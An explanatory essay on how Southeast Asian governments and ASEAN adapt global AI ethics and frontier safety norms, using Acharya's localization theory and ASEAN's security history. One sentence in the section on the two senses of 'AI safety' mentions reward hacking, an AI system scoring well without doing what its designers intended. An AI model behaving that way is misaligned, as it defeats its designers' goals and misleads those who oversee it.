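# How Southeast Asia adapts global AI safety norms

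## What are AI norms, and what kind of body is ASEAN?

In the past few years, Southeast Asian governments have written guides, laws and institutional plans for artificial intelligence (AI). Most of the ideas in these documents came from outside the region, and the governments changed the foreign principles as they adopted them. Scholars of international relations call this localization, in which local actors rebuild a foreign norm to fit their existing beliefs and practices. All eleven states in the region belong to the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), an organisation with few legal powers and strong customs about how its members treat one another.

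### Norms, soft law and binding law

A norm is a shared expectation about how a given kind of actor should behave, whether or not a law enforces it. This definition has been standard in political science since the 1990s. In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) reported general agreement on it and added that a norm can be regional without being global, and weak or strong.

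The word "shared" matters most, because nobody can create a norm just by announcing it. *Cybersecurity and the Concept of Norms* (Finnemore, 2017) gives the example of commercial cyber-espionage. American officials argued against it for years, but a norm began to form only when China, Britain and other large economies joined them in opposing it.

Researchers cannot observe an expectation directly, so they look at how actors justify failing to meet it. The United States kept land mines in South Korea and went to some trouble to explain why, which Finnemore and Sikkink take as a sign that it recognised the emerging norm against mines. The same method works for AI. One expectation is that a company will test one of the world's most capable models for dangerous abilities, such as help with building a biological weapon, before releasing it. A company that skipped the tests and then published its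 reasons would show that it recognised the norm it was breaking.

Soft law is written guidance that states or companies have no legal duty to follow. The ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics of February 2024, a voluntary text mainly for companies, is an example. Binding law creates duties that courts or regulators can enforce. The usual example is the European Union's AI Act. *AI Safety Governance, the Southeast Asian Way* (Chua, Tham and Okolo, 2025) contrasts the Act with voluntary frameworks because companies that ignore it face fines.

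A voluntary text can carry a stronger norm than a treaty, which may carry almost none, so the three should not be ranked with norms at the bottom and statutes at the top. Finnemore points out, for example, that Saudi Arabia is a party to the UN convention on discrimination against women, though she also notes that many professional norms in computing did start as good practice and end up in legislation.

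Finnemore also distinguishes norms from principles. A principle states a goal, often without saying who has to do what to reach it, and drafters can hide that gap with the passive voice ("AI systems should be made transparent"). A norm specifies who should do what. Governments find principles easier to agree on, because a principle "allows some fudging about behavioral obligations", but harder to use afterwards, because nobody in particular has failed when nothing happens. By this standard, much of what people call "AI norms" consists of principles that may or may not become norms.

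### Ethics principles and frontier safety norms

Global AI norms come in two families, with different addressees.

The ethics family is older. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, adopted its AI principles in 2019, when it had no Southeast Asian members. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in 2021. Both texts set out principles such as fairness, transparency, accountability and respect for human rights, and both cover almost anyone who builds or uses AI. For example, they cover a hospital in Manila that buys software to sort its patients, as well as the firm that sold the software.

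UNESCO's text comes with a questionnaire, the Readiness Assessment Methodology, that governments can use to assess how prepared they are to develop and govern AI. Although the text is not binding, Southeast Asian governments have widely taken up the questionnaire. By mid-2025, Chua and colleagues report, Indonesia and the Philippines had used it to develop policy, five more countries in the region were working through it, and Timor-Leste was preparing to start.

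The frontier safety family dates from November 2023, when the British government hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. It covers frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones in use. The models that meet this definition change as the technology advances. Chua and colleagues observe that GPT-3.5, OpenAI's 2022 model, might have counted as frontier at its release but later became commonplace. Frontier safety norms are aimed at the few companies that build such models and concern severe risks, such as mass-casualty weapons or the loss of human control over an AI system. They centre on developers' promises to test for those risks, set risk thresholds and act when a model reaches one.

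Frontier norms do not cover whether the Manila hospital's software treats poor patients fairly, and the hospital could not carry out a frontier safety commitment.

By Finnemore's distinction, the frontier family is more norm-like than the ethics principles because it specifies who should do what, but a much smaller group shares it. She describes a general trade-off in which a small, like-minded group can agree on deeper obligations but risks becoming isolated and ignored by the rest of the world. Ethics principles have almost universal assent but carry only thin obligations.

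### The two senses of "AI safety"

The phrase "AI safety" causes trouble because people use it for both families.

In the narrow sense, AI safety means preventing catastrophe from advanced AI. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces this tradition to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worried about machines far more intelligent than people, and then to a technical agenda on problems such as reward hacking, where a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) calls the narrow sense "the Catastrophic Conception" and finds it as old as the phrase "AI safety", but argues that the field is better off without a sharp line between catastrophic and ordinary harms.

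The broad sense of "safety" covers any harm. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI, defines safety as "the absence of harm to people or the environment" and stresses that acceptable risk depends on the sector and the people affected. By that definition, a biased loan model and a deepfake are both safety problems. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) suggests that the two senses became mixed because the gravity of the catastrophic scenarios probably helped make "safety" prominent in international reports, which then applied the word to the whole range of risks from advanced AI.

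Writers on Southeast Asia tend to use "safety" in the broad sense. Chua and colleagues include fairness, transparency and accountability under safety, and emphasise "institutional readiness, risk management, and developmental goals". Two of them work for AI Safety Asia, a non-profit that promotes AI governance in the region. They also count language models for under-served languages as safety initiatives. By that definition, a Khmer chatbot would be a safety project, but most people who use the term in the narrow sense would not expect it to be called one.

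They do separate "catastrophic" from "societal" risks, which lets them report that, as of mid-2025, ASEAN's governance work dealt mainly with traditional AI, which classifies and predicts. The work had recently expanded to generative AI, but did not cover agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own) or artificial general intelligence. The word "safety" in the title of an ASEAN text is therefore not enough to tell which family of norms the drafters had in mind. In Myanmar and Timor-Leste, for instance, discussion of AI risk centres on misinformation, deepfakes and cybercrime.

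### ASEAN and the ASEAN Way

Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand founded ASEAN in Bangkok on 8 August 1967. Brunei joined in 1984, Vietnam in 1995, Laos and Myanmar in 1997 and Cambodia in 1999. Timor-Leste became the eleventh member on 26 October 2025, according to ASEAN. Together the members have roughly 700 million people.

ASEAN's members differ widely in wealth and about as widely in their capacity to govern AI. Singapore is one of the richest countries in the world per head, while Myanmar is one of the poorest in Asia and is in the middle of a civil war. A 2024 index of responsible AI cited by Chua and colleagues ranked Singapore eleventh in the world and put Laos and Myanmar in the bottom 15 percent. In mid-2025 six members had national AI strategies (Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand, Vietnam and the Philippines), while Brunei, Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar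 and Timor-Leste had yet to publish one. Chua and colleagues also counted at least 45 AI-related policy documents for Singapore since 2020 and 12 for Malaysia. These counts are a crude measure and include documents unrelated to safety, but the order of magnitude is probably right.

The ASEAN Way holds the group together through working habits of consensus, non-interference in members' affairs and a preference for informal, non-binding agreements. Officials often trace the consensus part to village deliberation in Indonesia and Malaysia, and the Malay words *musyawarah* (consultation) and *mufakat* (consensus) are still used for it. The politics of the 1960s explain at least as much. Indonesia had just ended an armed campaign against the new federation of Malaysia, the Philippines claimed the Malaysian state of Sabah, and Singapore had left the federation on bad terms in 1965. Most of the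 founders were young states, several faced insurgencies at home, and the Cold War was being fought nearby in Vietnam. Such governments valued a promise of non-interference from their neighbours more than any joint policy. In 1971 they extended the principle to outside powers by declaring the region a zone of peace, freedom and neutrality.

Forty years after founding ASEAN, the members put the habits into a treaty, the *2007 Charter of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations* (2007). Article 2 lists non-interference among the organisation's principles, alongside democracy and human rights, with no rule for cases where they conflict. Article 20 bases decisions on consultation and consensus. Consensus here means that no member objects, so one government can block a text. If the members cannot agree, their leaders may choose how to make the decision, but the leaders also work by consensus.

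ASEAN was designed to have little power to enforce its agreements. The Secretary-General, who heads the secretariat in Jakarta, must "facilitate and monitor progress" in carrying out agreements and report to the leaders once a year. The Charter gives the office no power to fine, inspect or give orders. Serious breaches go to the leaders, who include the offending government's own leader, and there is no procedure for expelling a member. Members fund the secretariat equally, with Singapore paying as much as Laos, so the poorest members have a strong interest in keeping its budget small.

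Under Article 21, some states may go ahead without reluctant members, an arrangement known as the ASEAN Minus X formula. The formula applies only to implementing economic commitments, and all members must first agree to use it.

The ASEAN Way is a preference that economic interest can outweigh, so ASEAN can still make binding agreements, at least on trade. In 2023, its members began negotiating a Digital Economy Framework Agreement, which covers regulatory cooperation on AI among many other subjects. Xinhua's *49th ASEAN Summit kicks off in Philippines* (2026) reports that ministers signed the agreement on 14 November 2026 and that the secretariat expects it to enter into force in early 2027.

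### From working group to summit

A digital policy text can pass through five levels:

1. The ASEAN Working Group on AI, set up in 2024 under Singapore's lead, coordinates the region's work on AI governance.
2. The digital senior officials oversee the working group and prepare the ministers' business.
3. The digital ministers have met once a year since 2021. The Charter's list of ministerial bodies, which ASEAN last updated in December 2025, places them in the Economic Community, one of ASEAN's three pillars. The Political-Security Community is another.
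4. The Economic Community Council receives the ministers' reports and makes recommendations to the leaders.
5. The ASEAN Summit of heads of state or government, which normally meets twice a year, takes the final decision. The foreign ministers prepare its meetings.

Every member has a seat at each level, so a clause that one government dislikes can fall out at any of them.

Few texts need to pass through every level of ASEAN, from working groups to leaders. The ASEAN Guide came out at the digital ministers' meeting in Singapore in early 2024. The same meeting set up the working group, so the Guide cannot have started in that group. The Guide's 2025 supplement on generative AI also came out at a ministers' meeting. It built on a discussion paper that the science and technology committee, a separate track, had written with the American aid agency USAID. The leaders did agree to set up the ASEAN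 AI Safety Network, in October 2025. Malaysia, that year's chair, had pushed for it. The chair rotates annually in alphabetical order and presides over the summit and the community councils, so each government gets a year in which its own project has a good chance of being approved.

ASEAN has not necessarily adopted every document that appears on its website. A Responsible AI Roadmap for 2025–2030, which had American support, appeared there in early 2025, but Chua and colleagues note that ASEAN had neither endorsed nor implemented it by the middle of the year.

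The placement of AI under ASEAN's economic pillar also matters because new norms take on some of the character of the institution that houses them. Finnemore cites the example of surveillance software, where states chose an arms-export forum and got rules that favoured security over the needs of researchers. ASEAN handles AI alongside digital trade and telecommunications, and Chua and colleagues found that AI safety often gets diluted there within wider digital-economy programmes. Officials who spend most of their time on growth and market integration are a more natural audience for guidance to companies than for a discussion of catastrophic risk.

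### A region that uses and hosts AI

Southeast Asia matters to the spread of AI norms because it has many AI users and hosts a growing amount of AI infrastructure. About 243 million people there, 58 percent of the working population, have taken up generative AI, according to an annual study by Google, the Singaporean state investor Temasek and the consultancy Bain, summarised in Xinhua's *Southeast Asia digital economy to reach 368 bln USD in 2026* (2026). Google sells AI, which may bias the figure, and the figure doesn't measure how much people use it. Even half that number would still be a large population exposed to the models' errors.

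The hosting is concentrated in Malaysia. *Southeast Asia data centre investment to hit $35bn by 2031* (Stan, 2026) reports market research by the firm Arizton that the region plans four times the data centre capacity it now runs, with Malaysia leading a pipeline of 6 gigawatts. Such plans often shrink, but some construction is under way. *Microsoft plans second Malaysia cloud region in Johor Bahru* (Rojas, 2026) describes a cloud region that Microsoft is preparing across the strait from Singapore, which will grow into its largest in Southeast Asia.

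Almost no one in Southeast Asia builds frontier models, which come mostly from American and Chinese companies. Local developers put much of their effort into models for the region's languages.

Hosting gives a government some leverage over those foreign companies, since they need its land, electricity and permits, but it also brings dependence. The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) warned in November that American restrictions on advanced chips could hurt Malaysian data centres that rely on Chinese demand. Malaysia has no say in those restrictions. At home, the pressure comes from residents. *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data center build-out* (Jim and Azhar, 2026) reports that protests over a data centre complex in Johor were the first of their kind in the country, and describes a wider anxiety about resources.

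Ethics principles fit this position fairly well because they can address the region's many AI users, but frontier safety norms fit it badly. Malaysia cannot usefully promise to test frontier models before release, because no Malaysian company releases any. Before a ministry buys a foreign model, Malaysia could ask what the developer has tested. It could also decide what an operator in Johor must disclose about the computing it hosts. But these commitments would differ from the ones developers have made.

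## What does localization theory say happens to an imported norm?

In *How Ideas Spread* (2004), the international relations scholar Amitav Acharya argued that groups debating an imported norm usually rework it rather than accept or reject it whole. He tested the idea on ASEAN, which in the 1990s adopted one foreign security norm and rejected another.

### Accounts of teaching and accounts of fit

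When Acharya wrote, scholars mostly explained the spread of norms in one of two ways. In the older account, which he calls moral cosmopolitanism, outside campaigners and international organisations teach universal norms to local people, and locals who resist look immoral or at best backward. Its proponents most often cited the campaigns against land mines, chemical weapons, whaling and racism.

Acharya thought this account was right about a small part of world politics. It suits principles that separate good from evil, such as the norm against genocide. Many other norms combine a moral claim with a practical one about what works, and the people receiving them can be more selective. Most AI norms are mixed in this way. A rule about testing models, for example, depends partly on which tests are good. He also complained that the older account biased scholars toward seeing global norms as good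 and regional or national ones as obstacles.

The newer account started from the receiving country. The political scientist Jeffrey Checkel wrote that a foreign norm spreads faster when it has a "cultural match", meaning that the country's laws, officials and public debate already support what the norm requires. Acharya agreed that fit matters but objected that these scholars treated it as a fixed fact about a norm and a country. He wanted to explain how people make a match where none exists. Theories of fit are also better at explaining why something could not happen than why something did.

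Two existing ideas, framing and grafting, came closer to what Acharya wanted. Framing means presenting a norm in terms that an audience already cares about, as campaigners against apartheid did when they linked their cause to the civil rights debate in the United States. Grafting means attaching a new norm to an existing norm on a similar matter, as the campaign against chemical weapons did when it built on a much older norm against poison. But in studies of framing and grafting, outsiders usually do both, and the new norm's content stays more or less intact. Acharya argued that the older norm can also change the newer one.

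### Where the idea of localization comes from

Acharya defines localization as the active construction of foreign ideas by local actors, through discourse, framing, grafting and cultural selection, until the ideas reach "significant congruence with local beliefs and practices". Localization may begin with framing, such as a ministry explaining a foreign rule in familiar words, but it goes on to change the rule itself.

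A group's cognitive prior is the set of beliefs and practices it already holds when a foreign norm arrives. Some may be recent or come from elsewhere. Acharya allows that a group may have borrowed a norm from international law, written it into its founding documents and come to regard it as part of its identity. ASEAN's founders, for example, took non-interference from the existing principle of state sovereignty, and by the 1990s it was as local as any other ASEAN norm.

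He took the concept from historians of early Southeast Asia, who had argued for decades about how Indian religion and political ideas reached the region. Acri (2017), in *“Local” vs. “Cosmopolitan” in the Study of Premodern Southeast Asia*, describes the nationalist scholars of Kolkata who wrote of peaceful Indian colonies. One of them, R.C. Majumdar, believed that the people of Champa, in what is now Vietnam, had "cheerfully submitted to their foreign masters". Others credited Indian traders. The Dutch economic historian Jacob van Leur rejected both explanations and argued that Southeast Asian rulers had sought out Indian ideas because they were useful.

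Oliver Wolters, the historian who popularized the word "localization", explained why early Southeast Asian chiefs found Hindu devotion useful. *“Indianization”, “Localization” or “Convergence”?* (2012), Acharya's chapter in a later book, sets out Wolters's explanation. Early chiefs ruled as "men of prowess", whose followers believed they held unusual amounts of spiritual power, or "soul stuff". A chief could unite many small territories for a while, but his authority rarely outlived him. Hindu devotion offered a more durable form of authority. A ruler who identified himself with the god Shiva could claim a universal sovereignty that he could not express through local beliefs. Cambodia's kings did this through a god-king cult that began with the inauguration of Jayavarman II in AD 802.

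The kings who borrowed from India kept the belief in soul stuff, and the borrowing strengthened it. Wolters called this effect amplification, and Acharya applies the term to any standing a local norm gains from its association with a foreign one. He also cites the anthropologist Thomas Kirsch on Thai shrines, where worshippers placed Buddhist deities next to the local spirits. This gave Buddhism a local setting and made the spirits part of a world religion.

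Rulers were selective, too. They left out the Indian ideas that would have threatened the kingship or unsettled their subjects, which Acharya calls pruning.

This history is open to dispute. Acri finds the category of "the local" too vague to explain much, and notes that Wolters's picture of a distinctive region supplied part of ASEAN's intellectual basis. Acharya later used the same picture to explain how ASEAN behaves, which calls for some care.

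### What starts the borrowing, and when the old norm goes

Acharya lists several things that can make a group look abroad for new norms. A war or a depression may discredit existing rules. The balance of power may shift, or the great powers' interests may change, as they did at the end of the Cold War, when European ideas about security cooperation began to attract attention elsewhere. A new government may want new norms that serve its own interests. For instance, a young democracy can import human rights principles because they support its claim to rule. People may also imitate what seems to have worked for others.

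This explains why people want a new norm, but not what happens to the old one. Adapting an existing institution is usually easier than building a new one, which favours localization unless people have lost faith in the institution.

Displacement, the replacement of a local norm by a foreign one, happens under those circumstances. Acharya draws on two campaigns that Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink compared. Around the turn of the twentieth century, the campaign against foot-binding in China succeeded because Chinese reformers already wanted to improve the position of women as part of strengthening the nation. Foreign campaigners added moral force to the reformers' argument. In Kenya in the 1930s, a campaign against female circumcision failed because nationalists defended the practice as integral to their culture. People had tied the practice to their identity, which was under pressure from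 colonial rule.

What happens to an imported norm depends largely on what people think is wrong with their own practices. A foreign norm may replace a practice they think is harmful. They are more likely to keep a practice and add to it if they think it is sound but inadequate to some new problem.

### The four stages and their conditions

Acharya arranges the process in four stages and attaches a condition to each.

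In the prelocalization stage, local actors resist the foreign norm because they doubt that it is useful or applicable to them and fear its effect on existing beliefs. Localization can begin when some of them see that the norm might make their institutions more effective or legitimate without undermining them much. This requires that part of the existing order has lost credit or cannot cope with new challenges, which gives local actors a reason to borrow the norm, while another part remains strong, which gives them a reason to adapt it.

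In the next stage, local initiative, insider proponents borrow the norm and show their own society its value. Insider proponents are credible local actors who argue for a foreign norm in local terms. They may be officials, scholars or activists, as long as policymakers listen to them. This stage requires that such people exist and that nobody sees them as "stooges" of an outside power. It helps if they have won earlier arguments and if their society thinks of itself as unique, because such societies tend to rework what they import. In Acharya's Soviet example, supporters of a purely defensive military posture revived a defensive "tradition" in Soviet history so that critics would not accuse them of copying the West.

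During adaptation, local actors graft the foreign norm onto existing local norms and prune the parts that do not fit. Local practice may also change somewhat. This requires an existing norm to which the new one can be attached, so that the new norm adds to the local order rather than replacing it.

Acharya allows local actors to prune a foreign norm only "without compromising its core attributes". Wolters, his source, had no such requirement. In a passage that Acri quotes, Wolters described Indian materials as "drained of their original significance" before they could belong to a new whole. This difference hardly matters to a historian of kingship, since nobody needs Cambodian Shiva worship to do what Indian Shiva worship did. It matters a good deal for a safety norm, because its advocates want it to prevent the same harm wherever it is adopted.

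The last stage is amplification and what Acharya calls "universalization". New practices and instruments develop from the mixture, and the local influence on them remains easy to see. This stage requires that the borrowing can bring wider recognition to some part of the local order, as Buddhism did for the Thai spirits.

Acharya measures localization by how institutions change. An organisation that has localized a norm takes on new tasks or members, or creates new instruments, procedures or bodies, but keeps its original goals and the existing ranking of its norms. A foreign norm can therefore enter that ranking well below the top. He adds that familiarity may weaken resistance over the years and allow deeper change, including displacement of local norms.

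### Two proposals to change ASEAN

After the Cold War, ASEAN considered two ideas with foreign roots. "Cooperative security" meant discussing military matters with outside powers in a permanent forum. "Flexible engagement" meant that members could openly discuss one another's internal affairs when these affected the neighbours. In Acharya's analysis, the conditions for localization held in one case and failed in the other:

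| | Cooperative security | Flexible engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Local norm in its way | Keeping outside powers at a distance, which some members already doubted | Non-interference, which members still valued |
| Insider proponents | A network of think tanks from five countries | Two politicians, whose peers saw them as agents of the West |
| Local norms to graft it onto | The refusal to form a military pact; Indonesia's doctrine of "regional resilience" | None |
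| Gain in standing | The leading role in a forum that included the great powers | None, and a risk to that forum |
| Result | The ASEAN Regional Forum, 1994 | Two weak instruments |

### How common security became the ASEAN Regional Forum

Cooperative security began as a European idea called common security, which a commission led by the Swedish politician Olof Palme set out in 1982. The idea was that states should seek security together with their adversaries. They would give up balance-of-power politics, bring rivals into the same institutions and reassure one another through arms control and confidence-building measures, such as inviting foreign observers to large military exercises. Common security also linked security between states to how states behaved at home. Asian officials identified it with the Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe (CSCE), a forum of the Cold War blocs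 whose agreements included binding duties, intrusive verification and human rights.

From 1986, leaders from outside ASEAN proposed a similar arrangement for Asia and the Pacific. Mikhail Gorbachev suggested a Pacific conference along the lines of the CSCE. Joe Clark, Canada's foreign minister, wanted a "Pacific adaptation" of it. Gareth Evans, the Australian foreign minister, said in 1990 that "what Asia needs is a Europe-style CSCA", where the A stood for Asia.

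Acharya recounts several reasons ASEAN's members had to dislike this. They had avoided military cooperation among themselves, partly because it might have provoked Vietnam and China and partly because they expected it to divide ASEAN. Their zone of peace, freedom and neutrality aimed to reduce the role of outside powers, but the new forum would give those powers a legitimate place in the region's security. The CSCE's formal obligations were also very different from the ASEAN Way, and all of the proposals came from outsiders. Ali Alatas, a former Indonesian foreign minister, later told Acharya, "You cannot just take European institutions and plant them in Asia".

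Evans noticed the reaction, dropped the European analogy and began to present ASEAN's own record as the basis for anything new. The more important work took place in meetings between Western scholars and a network of Southeast Asian think tanks, the ASEAN Institutes of Strategic and International Studies (ASEAN-ISIS). Together they turned common security into cooperative security. They kept the inclusive membership and the rejection of deterrence, but pruned the legal obligations and the link between security and domestic politics, including human rights. In 1991 ASEAN-ISIS published its own call for a regional security dialogue, *A Time for Initiative*, which made an idea from Moscow, Ottawa and Canberra look local.

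The timing helped, because the war in Cambodia, which had occupied ASEAN's diplomats for years, was ending in a settlement and the organisation needed something else to do. The neutrality zone was already in trouble because Singapore and Thailand wanted closer defence ties with the United States. Parts of the new norm also sounded familiar. Its rejection of deterrence fitted well enough with ASEAN's long-standing refusal to become a military alliance, and Indonesia had spent part of the 1970s promoting "regional resilience", a doctrine that treated security as a shared concern. Alatas recalled that his colleagues felt "we had something to offer".

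Japan's foreign minister, Taro Nakayama, drew on ideas from ASEAN-ISIS when he proposed building a security forum out of the meetings that ASEAN's foreign ministers already held with their foreign partners. In January 1992, ASEAN's leaders agreed to use existing forums for security talks with outsiders. The ASEAN Regional Forum (ARF) first met in Bangkok in July 1994, with China, Japan, Russia, the United States, Australia, Canada and South Korea among its participants. Someone had suggested calling it the "Asian Regional Forum", but ASEAN kept its own name in the title.

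ASEAN shaped much more than the forum's name. At that first meeting, the great powers and the other participants endorsed ASEAN's Treaty of Amity and Cooperation, which centres on non-interference and the peaceful settlement of disputes, as a code of conduct. The annual ministerial meetings take place only in ASEAN countries, and when Acharya wrote, the forum had no secretariat. Its confidence-building measures were voluntary and involved no inspections. Under the forum's statement of method, reprinted by ISEAS, a research institute in Singapore, ASEAN "undertakes the obligation to be the primary driving force" and the process moves "at a pace comfortable to all participants". This is amplification on a large scale, since the habits of a group of small and middling states became the procedure for a forum of great powers.

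Not all the pruning reflected ASEAN's preferences, however. In the forum's 1995 Concept Paper, ASEAN proposed three stages: confidence-building, preventive diplomacy and "Development of Conflict-Resolution Mechanisms". The ministers adopted a vaguer last stage, the "elaboration of approaches to conflicts". Acharya attributes the softer wording to a sense that conflict resolution seemed too Western and intrusive. But ASEAN had written the original wording, and according to *Does the ARF Build Confidence?* (2015), China and similarly cautious participants insisted on the change. A theory about ASEAN's cognitive prior does not explain that change very well, because a great power wanted it and had a veto under the consensus rule.

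The foreign norm still succeeded by Acharya's measures. ASEAN took on a new task, the region gained its first permanent security organisation, and cooperative security displaced a local norm, the neutrality zone. Because non-interference remained the highest-ranked norm, the case also shows that localization and displacement can occur together.

The forum has changed less since then than its founders planned. Pacific Forum (2019), a research institute in Honolulu, credited the ARF with helping to build confidence among a diverse membership but found that it "falls far short of its own self-professed goals", which the 1995 paper had set out. Almost two decades after that paper, the ARF's concept paper on preventive diplomacy still listed consensus, voluntarism, non-coercion and non-interference as principles for the second stage (ASEAN Regional Forum, 2013). These principles had made the norm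 acceptable, but they were also keeping it shallow. Acharya allowed that familiarity might produce deeper change over the long term, but the ARF offers little evidence of this so far.

### Why flexible engagement failed

The Asian financial crisis of 1997 should have been a good moment for reform. It hurt several ASEAN members badly, and the organisation had no united response. Critics blamed the lack of a system for monitoring members' finances. Such a system was hard to set up because members did not comment on one another's affairs.

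In July 1997 Anwar Ibrahim, then Malaysia's deputy prime minister, proposed "constructive intervention", under which ASEAN would help its weaker members with elections, legal reform, training and the growth of civil society. Other members objected, and the proposal never reached ASEAN's official agenda. Surin Pitsuwan, the foreign minister of a new Thai government, took up the idea the following year. His officials thought Anwar's phrase sounded "too radical" and coined "flexible engagement" instead. A Thai government paper accepted non-interference as a principle but argued that the commitment "cannot and should not be absolute", since domestic trouble often spills over borders.

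Acharya traces both proposals to humanitarian intervention, a norm then gaining ground in the West, by which outsiders may step in when a state abuses its people or fails to protect them. Surin pruned the norm heavily, mentioning neither coercion nor sanctions and talking instead about financial crises, drugs, migrants and the environment. Pruning could remove the parts that ASEAN found alarming, but flexible engagement still failed because its central purpose was to allow open comment on a neighbour's internal affairs, which violated the principle of non-interference.

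Non-interference was also a much stronger norm than the neutrality zone had been. S. Jayakumar, Singapore's foreign minister, called it "the key reason" why no two members had gone to war since ASEAN's founding. Whether or not he was right, his colleagues evidently believed it. Malaysia's Abdullah Badawi added that members did raise sensitive matters with one another, but quietly. If so, the existing practice did not need fixing.

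Humanitarian intervention had weak insider proponents. ASEAN-ISIS could not agree about it and stayed out of the argument, leaving Anwar and Surin almost alone. Both were senior Southeast Asian politicians, yet their counterparts suspected them of promoting a Western agenda. Acharya concludes that although the two men were local, the inspiration for their ideas was not local enough. Whether someone counts as an insider proponent therefore depends on how the audience sees them, not on their nationality.

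Surin also could not point to a local norm that already did something similar. ASEAN had no record of promoting human rights together and did not require its members to be democracies. It had recently admitted Myanmar, then under military rule, against Western objections. Finally, the proposal offered ASEAN no new prestige. Members expected China to oppose it and feared it would harm the ARF, which was only four years old.

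Surin dropped the term "flexible engagement" at the foreign ministers' meeting in Manila in July 1998, and ASEAN nominally moved to "enhanced interaction". That phrase appeared in no official statement, but Haacke's *The concept of flexible engagement and the practice of enhanced interaction* describes some members pursuing it in their dealings with one another. The affair produced two instruments. The ASEAN Surveillance Process, which began in 1998, monitors the regional economy through a peer review that ASEAN called informal and simple. The other, a "Troika" of ministers, was to help in political and security crises without interfering in members' internal affairs. Acharya calls it "a paper instrument". Even when Indonesia's president asked for help in East Timor in 1999, during the violence that followed its vote for independence from Indonesia, ASEAN did not send a force.

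Acharya writes that the stronger a local norm is, the more likely people are to localize a foreign norm instead of accepting it whole. Yet non-interference was ASEAN's strongest norm, and it led to something close to rejection of flexible engagement. The two cases suggest that a strong local norm encourages localization when the foreign norm can be made subordinate to it, but blocks the foreign norm when one of the two has to give way. Cooperative security could be made subordinate to non-interference once it no longer included human rights, while flexible engagement was incompatible with it.

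Acharya uses the two cases to argue against explanations based on power. The United States at first opposed cooperative security, while flexible engagement was closer to how Americans and Europeans wanted Asian governments to deal with one another. If the preferences of powerful states had decided the outcome, ASEAN should have adopted flexible engagement and rejected cooperative security. Washington and Beijing became more receptive to a security forum only after ASEAN had taken charge of it. Some scholars replied that ASEAN created the ARF to keep the United States in the region. Acharya answers that only Singapore and Thailand supported that aim, and that offering the Americans military bases would have served it better. Economic interdependence doesn't explain the outcome either, because a region in a shared financial crisis should have welcomed closer scrutiny.

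Acharya has more trouble ruling out domestic politics as an explanation. Authoritarian governments had an obvious reason to fear flexible engagement and much less reason to fear a security forum without a human rights agenda. He concedes that this may explain part of the difference, but replies that the interests of such governments were already built into non-interference. His best evidence is that Thailand and the Philippines, two of the more democratic members, stayed with the consensus after losing the argument. This suggests loyalty to the group's norms, but the two governments also had few allies and may have decided that it was not worth continuing to argue.

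### When weaker states write rules of their own

Localization starts with a norm that comes from elsewhere. *Norm Subsidiarity and Regional Orders* (Acharya, 2011) added a second process, norm subsidiarity, in which local actors create rules to protect their autonomy from more powerful states. They may do this because they fear domination or abuse by those states, or because they feel those states have neglected them or broken rules meant to apply to everyone.

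Acharya's main case is the Asia-Africa Conference of 1955 in Bandung, Indonesia. There, a group of leaders from newly independent countries, led by India's Jawaharlal Nehru, opposed Cold War alliances, particularly the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization, an American-backed pact. They were proposing to the great powers a rule for how they should treat the rest of the world, rather than adapting a Western norm to local preferences. Acharya finds similar behaviour in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa, and concludes that norms also spread from weaker states to the international system.

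In localization, local actors import a norm and alter it for use at home, whereas in subsidiarity they write a rule and promote it abroad. Localization can lead to subsidiarity. ASEAN, for example, localized common security, then used the resulting forum to get outside powers to endorse its own treaty as a code of conduct.

The distinction between localization and subsidiarity is useful for AI because Southeast Asian governments have reasons to do both. An ASEAN guide that takes the OECD's principles and removes or softens some of them would be localization. A rule that foreign developers must test their models in Khmer or Lao before selling them in the region would be closer to subsidiarity, because it would respond to neglect by powerful outsiders and make a demand on them. Governments can localize a principle without any developer's cooperation, but a testing rule like this achieves little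 unless foreign developers decide to follow it.

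## How can adaptation be told apart from imitation or rejection?

Acharya's theory predicts that ASEAN will keep part of a foreign text and drop the rest. Several other theories predict the same outcome for different reasons. The resulting document might be a step towards full adoption, a show for foreign donors or just the version that took the least effort. Nobody can tell from the text alone which theory is right.

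### What the rival theories expect

Finnemore and Sikkink describe three stages in the life cycle of a successful norm. Campaigners first persuade some governments to adopt it. After a tipping point, many others follow because they want to conform and look legitimate. This point rarely comes before a third of all states have adopted the norm. In the last stage, internalization, people take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it.

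"International Norm Dynamics and Political Change" uses women's suffrage as its main example of a norm cascade, in which adoption speeds up once enough states have accepted a norm. Twenty states adopted women's suffrage between 1848 and 1930, and about 48 more did so in the next twenty years. Before 1930 no country gave women the vote without strong pressure from suffrage organisations at home, but afterwards some governments did so without it. Differences in domestic politics therefore matter most early in a cascade. If ASEAN's AI texts are part of one, we would expect later versions to restore the parts of the global norms that the first versions left out.

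Finnemore and Sikkink don't claim that every norm completes the cycle, and *Norm internalisation revisited* (2020) questions the last stage. It argues that a norm can be formally valid and widely accepted but still contested.

Decoupling theory concerns what governments do after they sign an agreement. Jetschke and Rüland (2009), in *Decoupling Rhetoric and Practice*, asked why ASEAN's members keep announcing cooperation that they do not carry out. They argued that ASEAN copies the European model of integration while older political habits still limit what its members do. After the Cold War and again after the Asian financial crisis, ASEAN responded mostly with a mixture of localization and inertia, without a "fundamental change of practice". Decoupling can therefore occur alongside localization, as when a government carefully reworks a foreign norm and then ignores the result. Jetschke (2009),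 in *Institutionalizing ASEAN*, traced the gap between goals and achievements through ASEAN's first four decades, and Bae (2024), in *Enduring Hypocrisy as ASEAN's Organisational Problem?*, was still looking for its causes.

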